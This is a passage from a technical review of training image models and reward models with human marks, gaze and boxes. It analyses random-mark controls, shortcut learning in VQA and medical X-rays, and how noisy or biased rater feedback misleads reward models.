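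In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, including Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, tested an extreme case of this by drawing answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. Without using the picture, this method scored 83% on VQA-CP's yes/no questions, compared with 43% for an ordinary trained model. They also found that most teams had chosen their settings using the test set, which makes it easy to accidentally tune a method to the reversed answer frequencies. They recommended reporting "other" questions separately and testing the same trained model on ordinary held-out data.

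Shrestha and colleagues suggested another cause. The questions with human maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so fine-tuning on them could help regardless of which regions are marked. This can't be the full explanation, because the loss that uses no marks worked when they applied it to a random 1% of the training data.

That loss trains the model to give every answer a score of zero, while the ordinary loss still trains it to give the correct ones:

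$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p, a) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no targets. Here p is the model's score for an answer and a is its target. The sum of the two terms is smallest at p = a/(1 + λ). For λ = 1, this halves every score and leaves the top answer unchanged, so the gain must come from how brief fine-tuning shifts a network that hasn't reached this minimum. Shrestha and colleagues call this forgetting the training frequencies, but they didn't trace how it happens inside the network, so the exact mechanism is less certain than the result. The case against HINT and SCR doesn't depend on the mechanism, since it rests on the equal results from human and random marks.

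### Marks that beat random marks

Ying and colleagues replied in 2022 with VisFIS, the combination of four losses described earlier. They built new shifted test sets by changing answer frequencies, and chose their settings on ordinary held-out data. On VQA-HAT, the dataset with the maps from Das and colleagues, they tested only on "other" questions. They also ran the random-mark control. The table shows accuracy on the shifted test sets. "Random hiding" is a second comparison without marks, in which the model trains on extra copies of each picture with random objects removed.

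| Dataset and model | Source of the marks | Labels only | Random hiding | VisFIS, real marks | VisFIS, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (generated scenes), UpDn | Program | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA (photographs), UpDn | Program | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT (photographs), UpDn | People | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT | Program | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.8% | 71.8% |

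Real marks helped and random marks hurt in all four cases, which is good evidence that the information in the marks caused the improvement. VisFIS also raised accuracy on ordinary test data by 0.5 to 3.0 points, so its gains did not come from fitting that data worse.

The size of the gain depends on the comparison. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS scores 10.5 points higher than its random-mark version, 7.0 higher than training on labels alone and 4.7 higher than random hiding. Random marks hurt performance here, so the 10.5-point gap exaggerates what real marks contribute. The 4.7-point gap is the fairest measure. VisFIS leads the better of the two runs without marks by only 1.9 points on VQA-HAT, the one dataset that people marked, and by only 1.1 points with LXMERT, a stronger model.

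HINT and SCR each changed UpDn's shifted accuracy by at most 1.4 points on all three datasets, as Shrestha and colleagues would have predicted.

A method that Chang, Adam and Goldenberg designed for image classifiers in 2021 cut accuracy on the shifted VQA-HAT test from 28.8% to 18.0%, even with the human marks. It hides unmarked objects by shuffling the numbers that describe them. Ying and colleagues compared five ways of replacing those numbers on CLEVR-XAI. In one setting, shuffling gave 46% accuracy on ordinary data, while the other four gave 69% to 71%. Shuffling may therefore have caused the drop on VQA-HAT, although the full method lost only 1.4 points on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test.

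### Which losses needed the marks

Ying and colleagues tested each of the four losses alone, then ran the full method with random marks in one loss at a time and real marks in the other three. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, UpDn scored 36.8% with labels alone and 43.8% with the full method.

| Loss | This loss alone, real marks | Full method, random marks in this loss only |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (answer from the marked objects) | 40.9% | 36.7% |
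| Alignment (match the map to the mark) | 41.6% | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty (be unsure without the marked objects) | 38.3% | 41.9% |
| Invariance (no attribution outside the mark) | 38.9% | 44.2% |

Sufficiency depends most on correct marks. With random marks, it trains the model to answer from pictures that may not show the object the question is about, and the full method loses all of its gain. But hiding a different random set of objects each time provides 2.3 of the 4.1 points that Sufficiency adds when used alone.

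The penalty on attribution outside the mark worked just as well with random marks, so any benefit it adds to the full method doesn't seem to come from knowing which objects matter. This loss is the closest of the four to the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, so the result is a reason to include a control when using such a penalty on a reward model. The advantage of combining all four losses is also uncertain, since Dembinsky and colleagues did not find it in their 2026 tests.

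### When a plausible map means a correct answer

Ying and colleagues also checked whether answers were more often correct when the attribution map agreed with the mark, using about 4 million individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI. They used erasure tests to sort the predictions by how faithful their maps were.

Among the most faithful maps, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the mark and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that better reasons caused the correct answers. But if HINT's slightly more human-looking maps were not faithful, it could explain why they brought no benefit.

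VisFIS improved results on all three reliance tests. Accuracy using only the marked objects rose from 48.8% to 76.7%, but random hiding reached 73.6% without any marks. Ying and colleagues then asked whether these scores, measured on ordinary data, could predict which models would do well on the shifted test. They fitted a formula to 90 models, tested it on 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times.

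| Information used for the prediction | Correlation with shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.863 |
| Ordinary accuracy and the three reliance tests | 0.852 |
| Ordinary accuracy and the model's average confidence | 0.907 |

The reliance tests added nothing to what ordinary accuracy already predicted about how a model will do on shifted data, so Ying and colleagues advise against using them for that purpose.

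This may not hold for every shortcut. Their shifted test changes which answers go with which questions, while the reliance tests hide parts of the picture. A model could depend on the marked objects and still rely on the wording of the question. If a reward model's shortcut is the background of a clip, a test that changes the background measures that shortcut directly, so it could be a better guide than the shifted test was here.

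### Marks on the wrong objects

These methods may be weak partly because of how researchers prepared the marks. A person marks a place in the photograph, but UpDn receives a list of detected objects, so software has to match the marks to the objects. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their GQA training questions came with all the relevant objects in the model's input. For the other questions, the detector had missed or misnamed at least one relevant object. Matching by location also labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 had the right content.

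They added the missing objects to the training inputs and tested on shifted questions whose inputs were already complete. UpDn scored 62.5% without marks, 66.4% with VisFIS and marks matched by location, and 68.8% with VisFIS and marks matched by content. The two VisFIS models trained on the same inputs, so the extra 2.4 points come from better marks. This comparison is like a milder random-mark control, with mediocre marks in place of random ones, and it supports the view that VisFIS uses the information in the marks. HINT gained only 0.7 points from the same correction.

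The repair brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. Reich and Schultz attribute this to the dataset, because its object labels cover only 80 categories and answering its questions often depends on common sense as well as on a particular object. Even so, the clearest successes are all on datasets where a program generated the marks.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked whether models trained without marks relied on the relevant objects when they answered correctly. On a shifted version of GQA, UpDn got 44.6% of questions right, but it had not relied on those objects for two thirds of its correct answers. VQA-CP and the shifted version of VQA-HAT had the same problem. A model's score on these tests and its use of the picture can therefore each improve without the other. This means that the equal scores of HINT's versions and the higher scores of VisFIS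 don't show by themselves whether the models' reasons improved.

### What the control can settle

If real and random marks give the same gain, the information in the marks did not cause it. This result applies only to one training method on one test. Another method might still be able to use the same marks, as VisFIS did with the maps that HINT had used. If real marks do better, some information in them mattered, but random marks may have made the model worse. Measuring how much the real marks helped requires a run without marks, tuned just as carefully.

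The control also doesn't show which information in the human marks mattered. Human marks tend to fall near the middle of the picture, while random scores are spread evenly over the objects, so a model could beat its random-mark version just by learning that central objects tend to matter. Giving each picture the human mark from a different picture would test this, because the swapped marks would keep the usual sizes and positions but would no longer be tied to the picture's content.

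For a reward model, the choice of test set matters as much as the choice of marks. On the pushing task with a wall, the ordinary reward model of Hwang and colleagues ranked only 11% of pairs correctly after the backgrounds were swapped. Training that erased everything the model had learned would raise this to 50%, just as forgetting raised scores on VQA-CP. If the backgrounds were instead unrelated to the preferences, a model that used only the background would already score 50%, so forgetting would not raise its score.

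## Tests on medical scans and natural images

Marks most reliably removed planted shortcuts that sat in one small part of the picture, such as a corner. In real collections, a shortcut can spread across the whole image. For example, a hospital's equipment and settings may affect an entire X-ray, including the part a doctor would mark. The studies below use medical scans, leaves and photographs, and most test on data where the original shortcut no longer works. None trains a reward model, so applying their results to reward models is an inference.

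### Counting crosses

Viviano and colleagues tested a common assumption in medical imaging, that if a model does well on new data, its attribution map will highlight what an expert would use. They trained an 18-layer network in six ways: on labels alone, on images with shuffled backgrounds ("masked training"), with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, with GradMask, with ActDiff, and with ActDiff's adversarial variant.

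The first task uses synthetic pictures, each containing one or two crosses, and the model has to predict how many. In the 500 training pictures, a small box also gives the answer, because it sits in the bottom right corner when there are two crosses and in the bottom left when there is one. The test pictures swap the corners.

They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the model ranks every pair the wrong way round. The AUC corresponds to the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly.

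The model trained on labels alone had an AUC of 0. Masked training, ActDiff and the adversarial variant all taught the model to count crosses. The two gradient penalties stopped it from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across runs, AUC tended to be higher when the maps overlapped more with the crosses. Masked training was a partial exception, because the model classified the test pictures well but its maps still highlighted the box.

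### Heart disease tied to a hospital

The second task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training set, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of those without one came from the NIH. The test set reversed these proportions. A model that relied only on which collection an X-ray came from would therefore have an AUC of 0.10 on the test set.

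Viviano and colleagues marked every image with the same circle, which excluded the edges. They chose it because the two collections differ in regions far from the lungs, and because earlier models had relied on the patient's shoulder. The circle was their guess about where the shortcut lay, and no doctor outlined regions on the images.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Map overlap is the area shared by the mark and the map's most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they cover. The first overlap figure is for the input gradient, and the second is for an occlusion map, a leave-one-out map made by blanking out one square at a time.

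| Training | AUC, link reversed in test | AUC, no link in training or test | Map overlap, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.40 / 0.41 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Adversarial variant | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.36 / 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.57 / 0.50 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.38 / 0.43 |

Masked training recovered about 30% of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, but its maps did not improve. ActDiff and GradMask improved the maps a great deal and the AUC slightly. All three gains in accuracy or AUC are small compared with the variation between runs. The gains from masked training and GradMask are about twice their standard errors, and the gain from ActDiff is less than twice its standard error.

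The model trained with the gradient penalty did worse than the one trained on labels alone. The penalty may have been too weak to work, because the search for its weight stopped at 10, whereas Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. But a weak penalty would not explain why the model got worse.

### Pneumonia tied to the view

The third task used X-rays from a pneumonia-detection challenge, in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. Each X-ray was taken from either the front or the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the test, 90% had the other.

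| Training | AUC, link reversed in test | AUC, no link in training or test | Map overlap, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Adversarial variant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.11 / 0.08 |

ActDiff had the highest AUC, but its maps overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes than those of the model trained on labels alone. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Its advantage in overlap appeared mainly in the gradient map, which is closest to what GradMask trains. On the occlusion map, GradMask had the same overlap as the model trained on labels alone.

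As with the reversed answer frequencies in visual question answering, a model could raise its AUC here from 0.20 to 0.50 just by forgetting what it learned in training. GradMask's gain is therefore no evidence that it learned to find pneumonia. ActDiff and the adversarial variant did better. But Viviano and colleagues used validation images that also had the reversed link to choose each method's settings and decide when to stop training. ActDiff scored higher with the reversed link than with no link, which suggests that this choice may have contributed to its result.

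When the data contained no shortcut, masked training cut the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, possibly because only the pneumonia images have boxes. If masking therefore altered the two classes differently, the model would have learned to tell them apart by the masking, which ordinary X-rays don't have. A reward model could have the same problem if raters marked only the clip they preferred.

Neither the six-way comparison on hearts nor the one on pneumonia included random marks. ActDiff's lead over masked training on pneumonia (0.68 against 0.56) does suggest that comparing the network's internal values for the two images helps, though it did not help on hearts.

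### When the shortcut has no location

Viviano and colleagues conclude that "the root cause of poor generalization may not always be spatially defined". On the synthetic task, the shortcut was a box outside the crosses, so moving the map away from the box also reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut. On the X-rays, the average images for the two views differ across the lungs, shoulders and torso. A model restricted to the lungs can therefore still distinguish the views, just as a model restricted to the clothing could still use a colour cast.

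They suggest another reason why the maps didn't match the results. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter that learned a texture inside the mark will also respond to a similar texture outside it, and the map will highlight both places. A map that highlights areas outside the mark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a shortcut there.

They also note that the samples were small, the shifts were large, and all the real images were medical. They add that none of the methods could remove a shortcut inside the mark, and that the relationship between maps and accuracy might be stronger for methods that don't use masks. The results show that a team cannot use the map to decide whether the correction worked, though they don't rule out that good maps sometimes matter.

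### Leaves on a growth medium

A mark is more likely to help when a natural shortcut has a location in the image. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found such a shortcut by accident in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They photographed discs of sugar-beet leaf, some healthy and some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient jelly called agar. They photographed each disc daily for five days with a camera that recorded many wavelengths, including infrared, producing 2,410 images. A network told the healthy and infected samples apart with 99% accuracy, although only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

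The result looked too good, so the team examined the network's attribution maps. For infected leaves, the maps highlighted the agar but very little of the spots. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflects light differently from agar under healthy ones.

A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. This one judgement covered the whole dataset, so nobody had to mark each image separately. The team used it to make a mask of the leaf tissue for each image, then retrained the network with a penalty on gradients outside the tissue. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

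The team had no images from another laboratory, so they replaced the background of each test image with a constant value. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing would give 50%.

| Test images | Labels only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average value of the training backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average value of the whole training images | 50% | 82% |

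The corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one on ordinary images and better once the agar carried no information. This directly tests reliance on a shortcut that nobody planted, so it is some of the best evidence for the method. Schramowski and colleagues also chose the penalty strength by looking at the maps, not by tuning it on the altered images. They compared the corrected model only with the uncorrected one and had no random-mark control. The gap between 95% and 82% could mean that the corrected model still used the agar to some extent or that the unfamiliar background made it perform worse.

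The same penalty failed on ordinary colour images of the leaves. No strength the team tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, made the network ignore the background in every run. The team attributes this to the missing wavelengths, since the network that the penalty had corrected relied mainly on light outside the visible range. Penalising a shortcut helps only if the input contains enough real evidence to replace it. The same problem would arise for a reward model if its camera could not capture what the rater was judging.

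Another test used photographs of animals and buses, in which the horse pictures had a source tag in one corner. Penalising attribution on the tag removed it from the attribution maps, but accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 78% to 73%. That drop would be expected if the tag had been helping the model classify the pictures, but showing that the model had improved would require a test on horse pictures without tags.

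### A few boxes on photographs

Outlining an object exactly takes time, so Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used boxes that people had drawn. Their loss rewards the share of positive attribution, A⁺, that falls inside the box m:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\,\frac{\sum_p m_p A_p^{+}}{\sum_p A_p^{+}}$$

If attribution totals 6 inside the box and 4 outside, the loss is −0.6. The model doesn't have to spread its attribution evenly over the box, which matters because a box around a bird also contains some sky.

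The training and test images came from the same source in two standard photograph collections, VOC and COCO. Drawing boxes on only 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 percentage points on VOC, with a small loss of accuracy. The team found a general trade-off between accuracy and attribution inside the box, although some models improved on both. They point out that context, such as a rider beside a bicycle, remains useful when the test images also contain it.

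The more informative test used Waterbirds-100, which combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, but in the test images either kind of bird can appear on either background. The background is a shortcut that was added deliberately, but it fills most of the picture and looks natural. Rao and colleagues used boxes on 1% of the training images and averaged their results over four runs.

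| Training | Waterbirds on land classified correctly | All test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Loss above | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Loss that fills the box evenly | 51.1% | 69.5% |

They had no random-mark control, but a second experiment is close to an inverted-mark control. They trained the model to name the background instead of the bird, and marked everything outside the box. Because bird and background always match in training, both experiments use the same training images and labels, and only the mark differs.

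With labels alone, the model correctly classified 43.4% of the waterbirds on land. Marking the bird raised this to 56.1%, and marking the background lowered it to 37.2%. General regularisation should not change accuracy on the same images in opposite directions, so this is good evidence that the location of the mark mattered. Even with the bird marked, the model still misclassified 44% of the waterbirds on land.

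### Marks drawn by other models

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replaced the human marks with machine-made ones. A language model lists features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A second model finds those features in each image, and their combined area S becomes the mark. The loss then raises the relevance Φ of each patch inside S and lowers it outside:

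$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

This method computes relevance by tracing the output score back through the network's layers. A separate term rewards the model for becoming more confident in its predictions. Training used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

The next table compares the accuracy of one vision transformer, ViT-B, using the machine-made marks and using annotated outlines of the whole object. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that earlier models got wrong. ObjectNet varies the background, viewpoint and position of objects. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and sculptures.

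| Test set | Before | Whole-object outlines | Machine-made feature marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |

Outlining whole objects produces most of the gain. The added advantage of marking features is small, and it is uncertain because the feature-mark method's score on ImageNet-A ranged from 24.1% to 27.8% across experiments by Elisha and colleagues.

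In tests that removed one term of the loss at a time, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1% without the term that lowers relevance outside the mark, and to 18.0% without the confidence term. Removing the term for the inside of the mark left accuracy unchanged.

Elisha and colleagues did not compare these marks with random ones. That matters because classes with no images in the fine-tuning set improved about as much on ImageNet-A (8.0 points on average) as classes with images in it (7.3 points). They conclude that the model learned to ignore backgrounds in general, and it may have. But similar gains would also be expected if the marks' content mattered little and the fine-tuning helped in some other way. The test sets can't show which explanation is right, because they change many things at once and don't isolate any one shortcut.

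In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) also used machine-made marks, but tested them only on images with planted shortcuts. A vision-language model given the prompt "digit" produced a map highlighting the digit in each image. A small convolutional network was trained first only to match that map, then to match it and classify the image. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2% on Decoy-MNIST. On coloured digits, it rose from 0.1% to 64.9%, compared with 31.0% for CDEP.

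Nobody had to draw the marks by hand, but making them relied on knowledge of the shortcut. For Decoy-MNIST, the prompts for the background included "corner patch". For the coloured digits, Yang and colleagues reduced each mark to a thin band along the digit's edge, to favour shape over colour. They didn't run a random-mark control either. Forgetting can't explain the result on coloured digits, since guessing would score only 10%, but a test with a random band might show how much the edge contributed.

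### Radiologists' gaze

Collecting gaze data takes little extra work because radiologists produce it while doing their normal jobs. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) recorded where five radiologists and three trainees looked as they each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. Software blacked out the parts of each image that the reader had not looked at, which left about a fifth of the image visible in a typical reading.

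The team first trained the whole network on the blacked-out images to grade the severity of lung disease. They then froze everything except the final classifier, which they retrained on the 80 original X-rays. At test time, the model received complete images and no gaze data.

On 2,897 other X-rays from the same health system, pooling the gaze of all eight readers raised the F1 score by 7.5 points. Using one reader's gaze raised it by an average of 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The team then tested the models, without retraining, on two outside collections, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA and MIMIC-Eye. These had simpler labels, so the models had to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The results are AUCs averaged over seven kinds of network, with ten runs of each.

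| Gaze used in training | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| One reader (average of eight) | 0.688 | 0.660 |
| Three trainees | 0.707 | 0.670 |
| Five radiologists | 0.708 | 0.665 |
| Four radiologists and one trainee | 0.712 | 0.669 |
| All eight | 0.730 | 0.682 |

All four groups improved on the first outside collection. On the second, none differed significantly from training without gaze, and gaze from single readers made the model slightly worse. The reader whose gaze helped most on the home data ranked last of the eight on both outside collections. Held-out accuracy on the home data was therefore a poor predictor of whose marks would help elsewhere.

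Even the gain on the first collection can't be credited to gaze alone. The model without gaze trained only its final classifier, while every gaze model retrained the whole network. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effect of gaze with that of the extra training. Larger groups also supplied more training images, although five radiologists supplied 68% more than three trainees and produced a slightly smaller gain on that collection. The study didn't include a model fully retrained on complete X-rays, which would have isolated the effect of the extra training, or one trained with random masks, which would have isolated the effect of the information in the gaze.

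Swapping marks between images would be an especially good control when the marks come from gaze, because much of a gaze map is the same for every chest X-ray. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists read 41 X-rays and looked longest at the four central squares of a 4 × 4 grid, over the lungs and heart. Different radiologists' gaze paths had correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

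### Rewarding attention in multimodal models

Recent work applies a similar idea to large models that reason in words about a picture. Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, trained such models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for directing attention to the right region. Software matched the object in each question and answer to an existing box in the dataset. Let a be the model's average attention to image patches inside the box, and v its average attention to all patches. Leaving out a small constant, the reward is

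$$r = \tanh\!\left(\log\frac{a}{v}\right)$$

The score is 0 when the box gets average attention, 0.6 when it gets twice the average and 0.8 when it gets three times the average. It is calculated using only the 30% of generated words and word fragments that the model was least certain about. The score comes from a fixed formula, not from a reward model that learns from human judgements.

Training with this attention reward and a reward for correct formatting raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on nine benchmarks from 59.6% to 64.0%. Replacing the attention reward with one for correct answers gave 60.9%, and using all three rewards gave 64.3%. InternVL3.5-8B gained 3.3 points with the attention reward and 2.8 with the reward for correct answers.

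Ou and colleagues also weakened an untrained model's attention to the relevant region on 100 questions, and accuracy fell from 14% to 3% as that attention went to zero. This supports the claim that the model needs the region to answer, but it doesn't show that extra attention to the region makes the model rely less on anything else, such as the wording of the question.

The benchmarks contain no known shortcut that works in training but fails in the test, so the gains could come from better perception, less use of shortcuts or both. The team did not try rewarding attention to random regions. That control would be especially useful here because the reward acts on attention weights, and in the earlier question-answering studies, supervising attention weights did not change the models' reliance on language shortcuts.

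## How the added feedback can mislead a model

Human marks can make a model worse, as happened when Viviano and colleagues trained on masked X-rays that contained no shortcut. The damage can come from the mark itself, from the way training hides the unmarked area, from a second shortcut, or from a penalty that changes little besides the attribution map. Nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers and robot policies. The only direct evidence from reward models comes from models that score text, and it concerns wrong preference labels rather than wrong marks.

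### People explain choices they did not make

A mark helps only if the rater knows why they preferred one clip. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose, gives some reason to doubt that raters know this. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

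People noticed the swap at once in only 13% of 354 trials, or 26% at most when those who mentioned it later are included. They caught swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They explained why they had chosen the wrong face with as much detail, emotion and confidence as they explained their real choices. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, while others gave a reason that fitted the face they had really picked, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn.

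Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of data used to train reward models for chatbots. Fifty online workers picked the better of two AI responses. On four trials per worker, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, labelled it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the swaps. One worker picked an answer about the planet Venus, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

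These error rates don't apply to ordinary annotation, where nobody swaps the responses. Wu's page also showed one response on its own, so the workers had to remember which text they had picked. But both experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation of a choice is weak evidence of what drove it. Neither experiment involved marking part of an image, so applying the results to marks is an inference. Keeping both clips on screen during marking would at least stop raters from explaining the wrong one.

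Wu also trained reward models for text after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. With 10% of the pairs swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the preferred response's average lead in score shrank much faster. That lead halved when about 16% of the pairs were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion.

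The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. If people prefer A to B with probability P, and a share ε of the labels is swapped, the training data show A winning with probability

$$P' = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

If A is preferred with probability P = 0.9 and a fraction ε = 0.1 of the labels are swapped, the labels favor A with probability P′ = 0.82, and the best-fitting score difference drops from 2.20 to 1.52. A still scores higher, so accuracy barely changes. As the real signal weakens, other cues account for more of the score. The correlation between score and response length was 0.16 with correct labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, though Wu appears to use a different correlation measure for each figure. When the model trained with half the labels swapped chose the best of up to 64 responses, its choices were no better than random, as judged by the reward model trained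 on correct labels. Its own scores still rose with the number of candidates, which would look like progress to a team with no better model for comparison.

Random errors don't change the order of A and B until half the labels are wrong, but no such threshold applies to a consistent bias in the marks. If raters tend to mark the face in a generated portrait because faces attract attention, collecting more marks will only repeat the mistake.

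### Gaze depends on the equipment

Recording gaze avoids asking people for their reasons, but people also look at things for reasons unrelated to the judgement. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, had people pick up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. Eight people did this with their bare hands, a hand-held robot gripper, a robot arm they moved directly, and a robot arm they moved to control a second one some distance away. With the remote arm, they looked at the gripper more and at the cutlery and cup less, probably because they couldn't feel what the gripper was doing. Eight others showed a similar shift when they saw the task from above through a headset.

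The team then trained a gaze predictor on each device's recordings. They used its predictions to train a robot policy with mask-based augmentation, which keeps the image clear near the predicted gaze point and blends the rest with fractal patterns. The task demonstrations were the same every time. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 16 attempts.

| Source of the gaze | Pick, familiar scene | Place, familiar scene | Pick, extra objects | Place, extra objects |
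|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Bare hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Leader arm | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Remote arm | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

In every column, gaze from bare hands helped and gaze from the remote arm hurt. Even with only sixteen attempts, a drop from 15 successes to 3 is far too large to be luck. The cause is less clear. Ishida and colleagues point out that the robot already had the gripper's position from its own sensors, so a clear view of the gripper added little. They also suggest that gaze spread over several objects is harder to predict, in which case the predictor may have caused part of the drop.

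Telling people to look at the object while picking it up and at the destination while placing it moved their gaze back towards the task on every device. The team trained its policies only on gaze recorded without that instruction, so nobody knows yet how much of the lost performance the instruction would restore. The experiment also had no reward model. A rater who only watches clips has no gripper to monitor, but the playback controls or the layout of the two clips could also draw their gaze away from the task.

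### Boxes that let the shortcut in

Even a rater who knows the reason may mark it too loosely. A round object that just fits a square box leaves 21% of the box as background, and a thin robot arm reaching diagonally across its box leaves far more. A penalty outside the mark doesn't apply to that background, and Sufficiency trains the model on it directly. Tighter marks are also risky because they can leave out relevant pixels, and Ghitu and colleagues found that penalising relevant pixels did the most harm.

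Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, avoid drawing altogether. Their method, CRAYON, shows a person the model's own attribution map for an image and asks a question such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" They collected answers from 5,893 online workers, two for each map, and left out the images on which the two disagreed. Let M be the original map and M′ the map during retraining, each scaled so that its largest value is 1. The two losses, summed over pixels p, are

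$$L_{\text{yes}} = \sum_p M'_p\,(1-M_p) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{no}} = \sum_p M'_p\,M_p$$

CRAYON trains the model to keep its attribution where it was after a "yes" and to move it somewhere else after a "no". Lee and colleagues report that CRAYON beat 12 other methods, including some that need more laborious marks, on three image-classification benchmarks. It came close to its best performance with answers for 10% of the training images.

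However, a "no" doesn't indicate where the attribution should go. Suppose the original map has a value of 1 on the background, 0.2 on the bird and 0 on a watermark. Moving all the attribution to the bird gives a loss of 0.2, but moving it all to the watermark gives a loss of zero. The label loss has to outweigh that difference, and it won't if the watermark also predicts the label. The wording of the question matters too. For photographs of faces, workers saw only the highlighted area and were asked if they could tell whether the person was smiling. A highlight that covered both the mouth and the hair would pass, even though hair colour was the shortcut in that dataset.

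### Hidden pixels can reveal the answer

Mask-based augmentation is supposed to remove information, but the hole it leaves has a size, a shape and a position, and any of these can predict the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this leak for classifiers retrained on masked images. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the image after filling. The information that x′ gives about the class, measured in bits, is

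$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask is known, and I(M;C) is the information in the mask alone. The subtracted term is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the outline is plainly visible in the filled image, that term is zero and the model can use all the information in the mask. Suppose raters draw large outlines on the clips they prefer and small ones on the clips they reject. The amount of grey then gives one bit per clip, so the model can decide every comparison without using the content.

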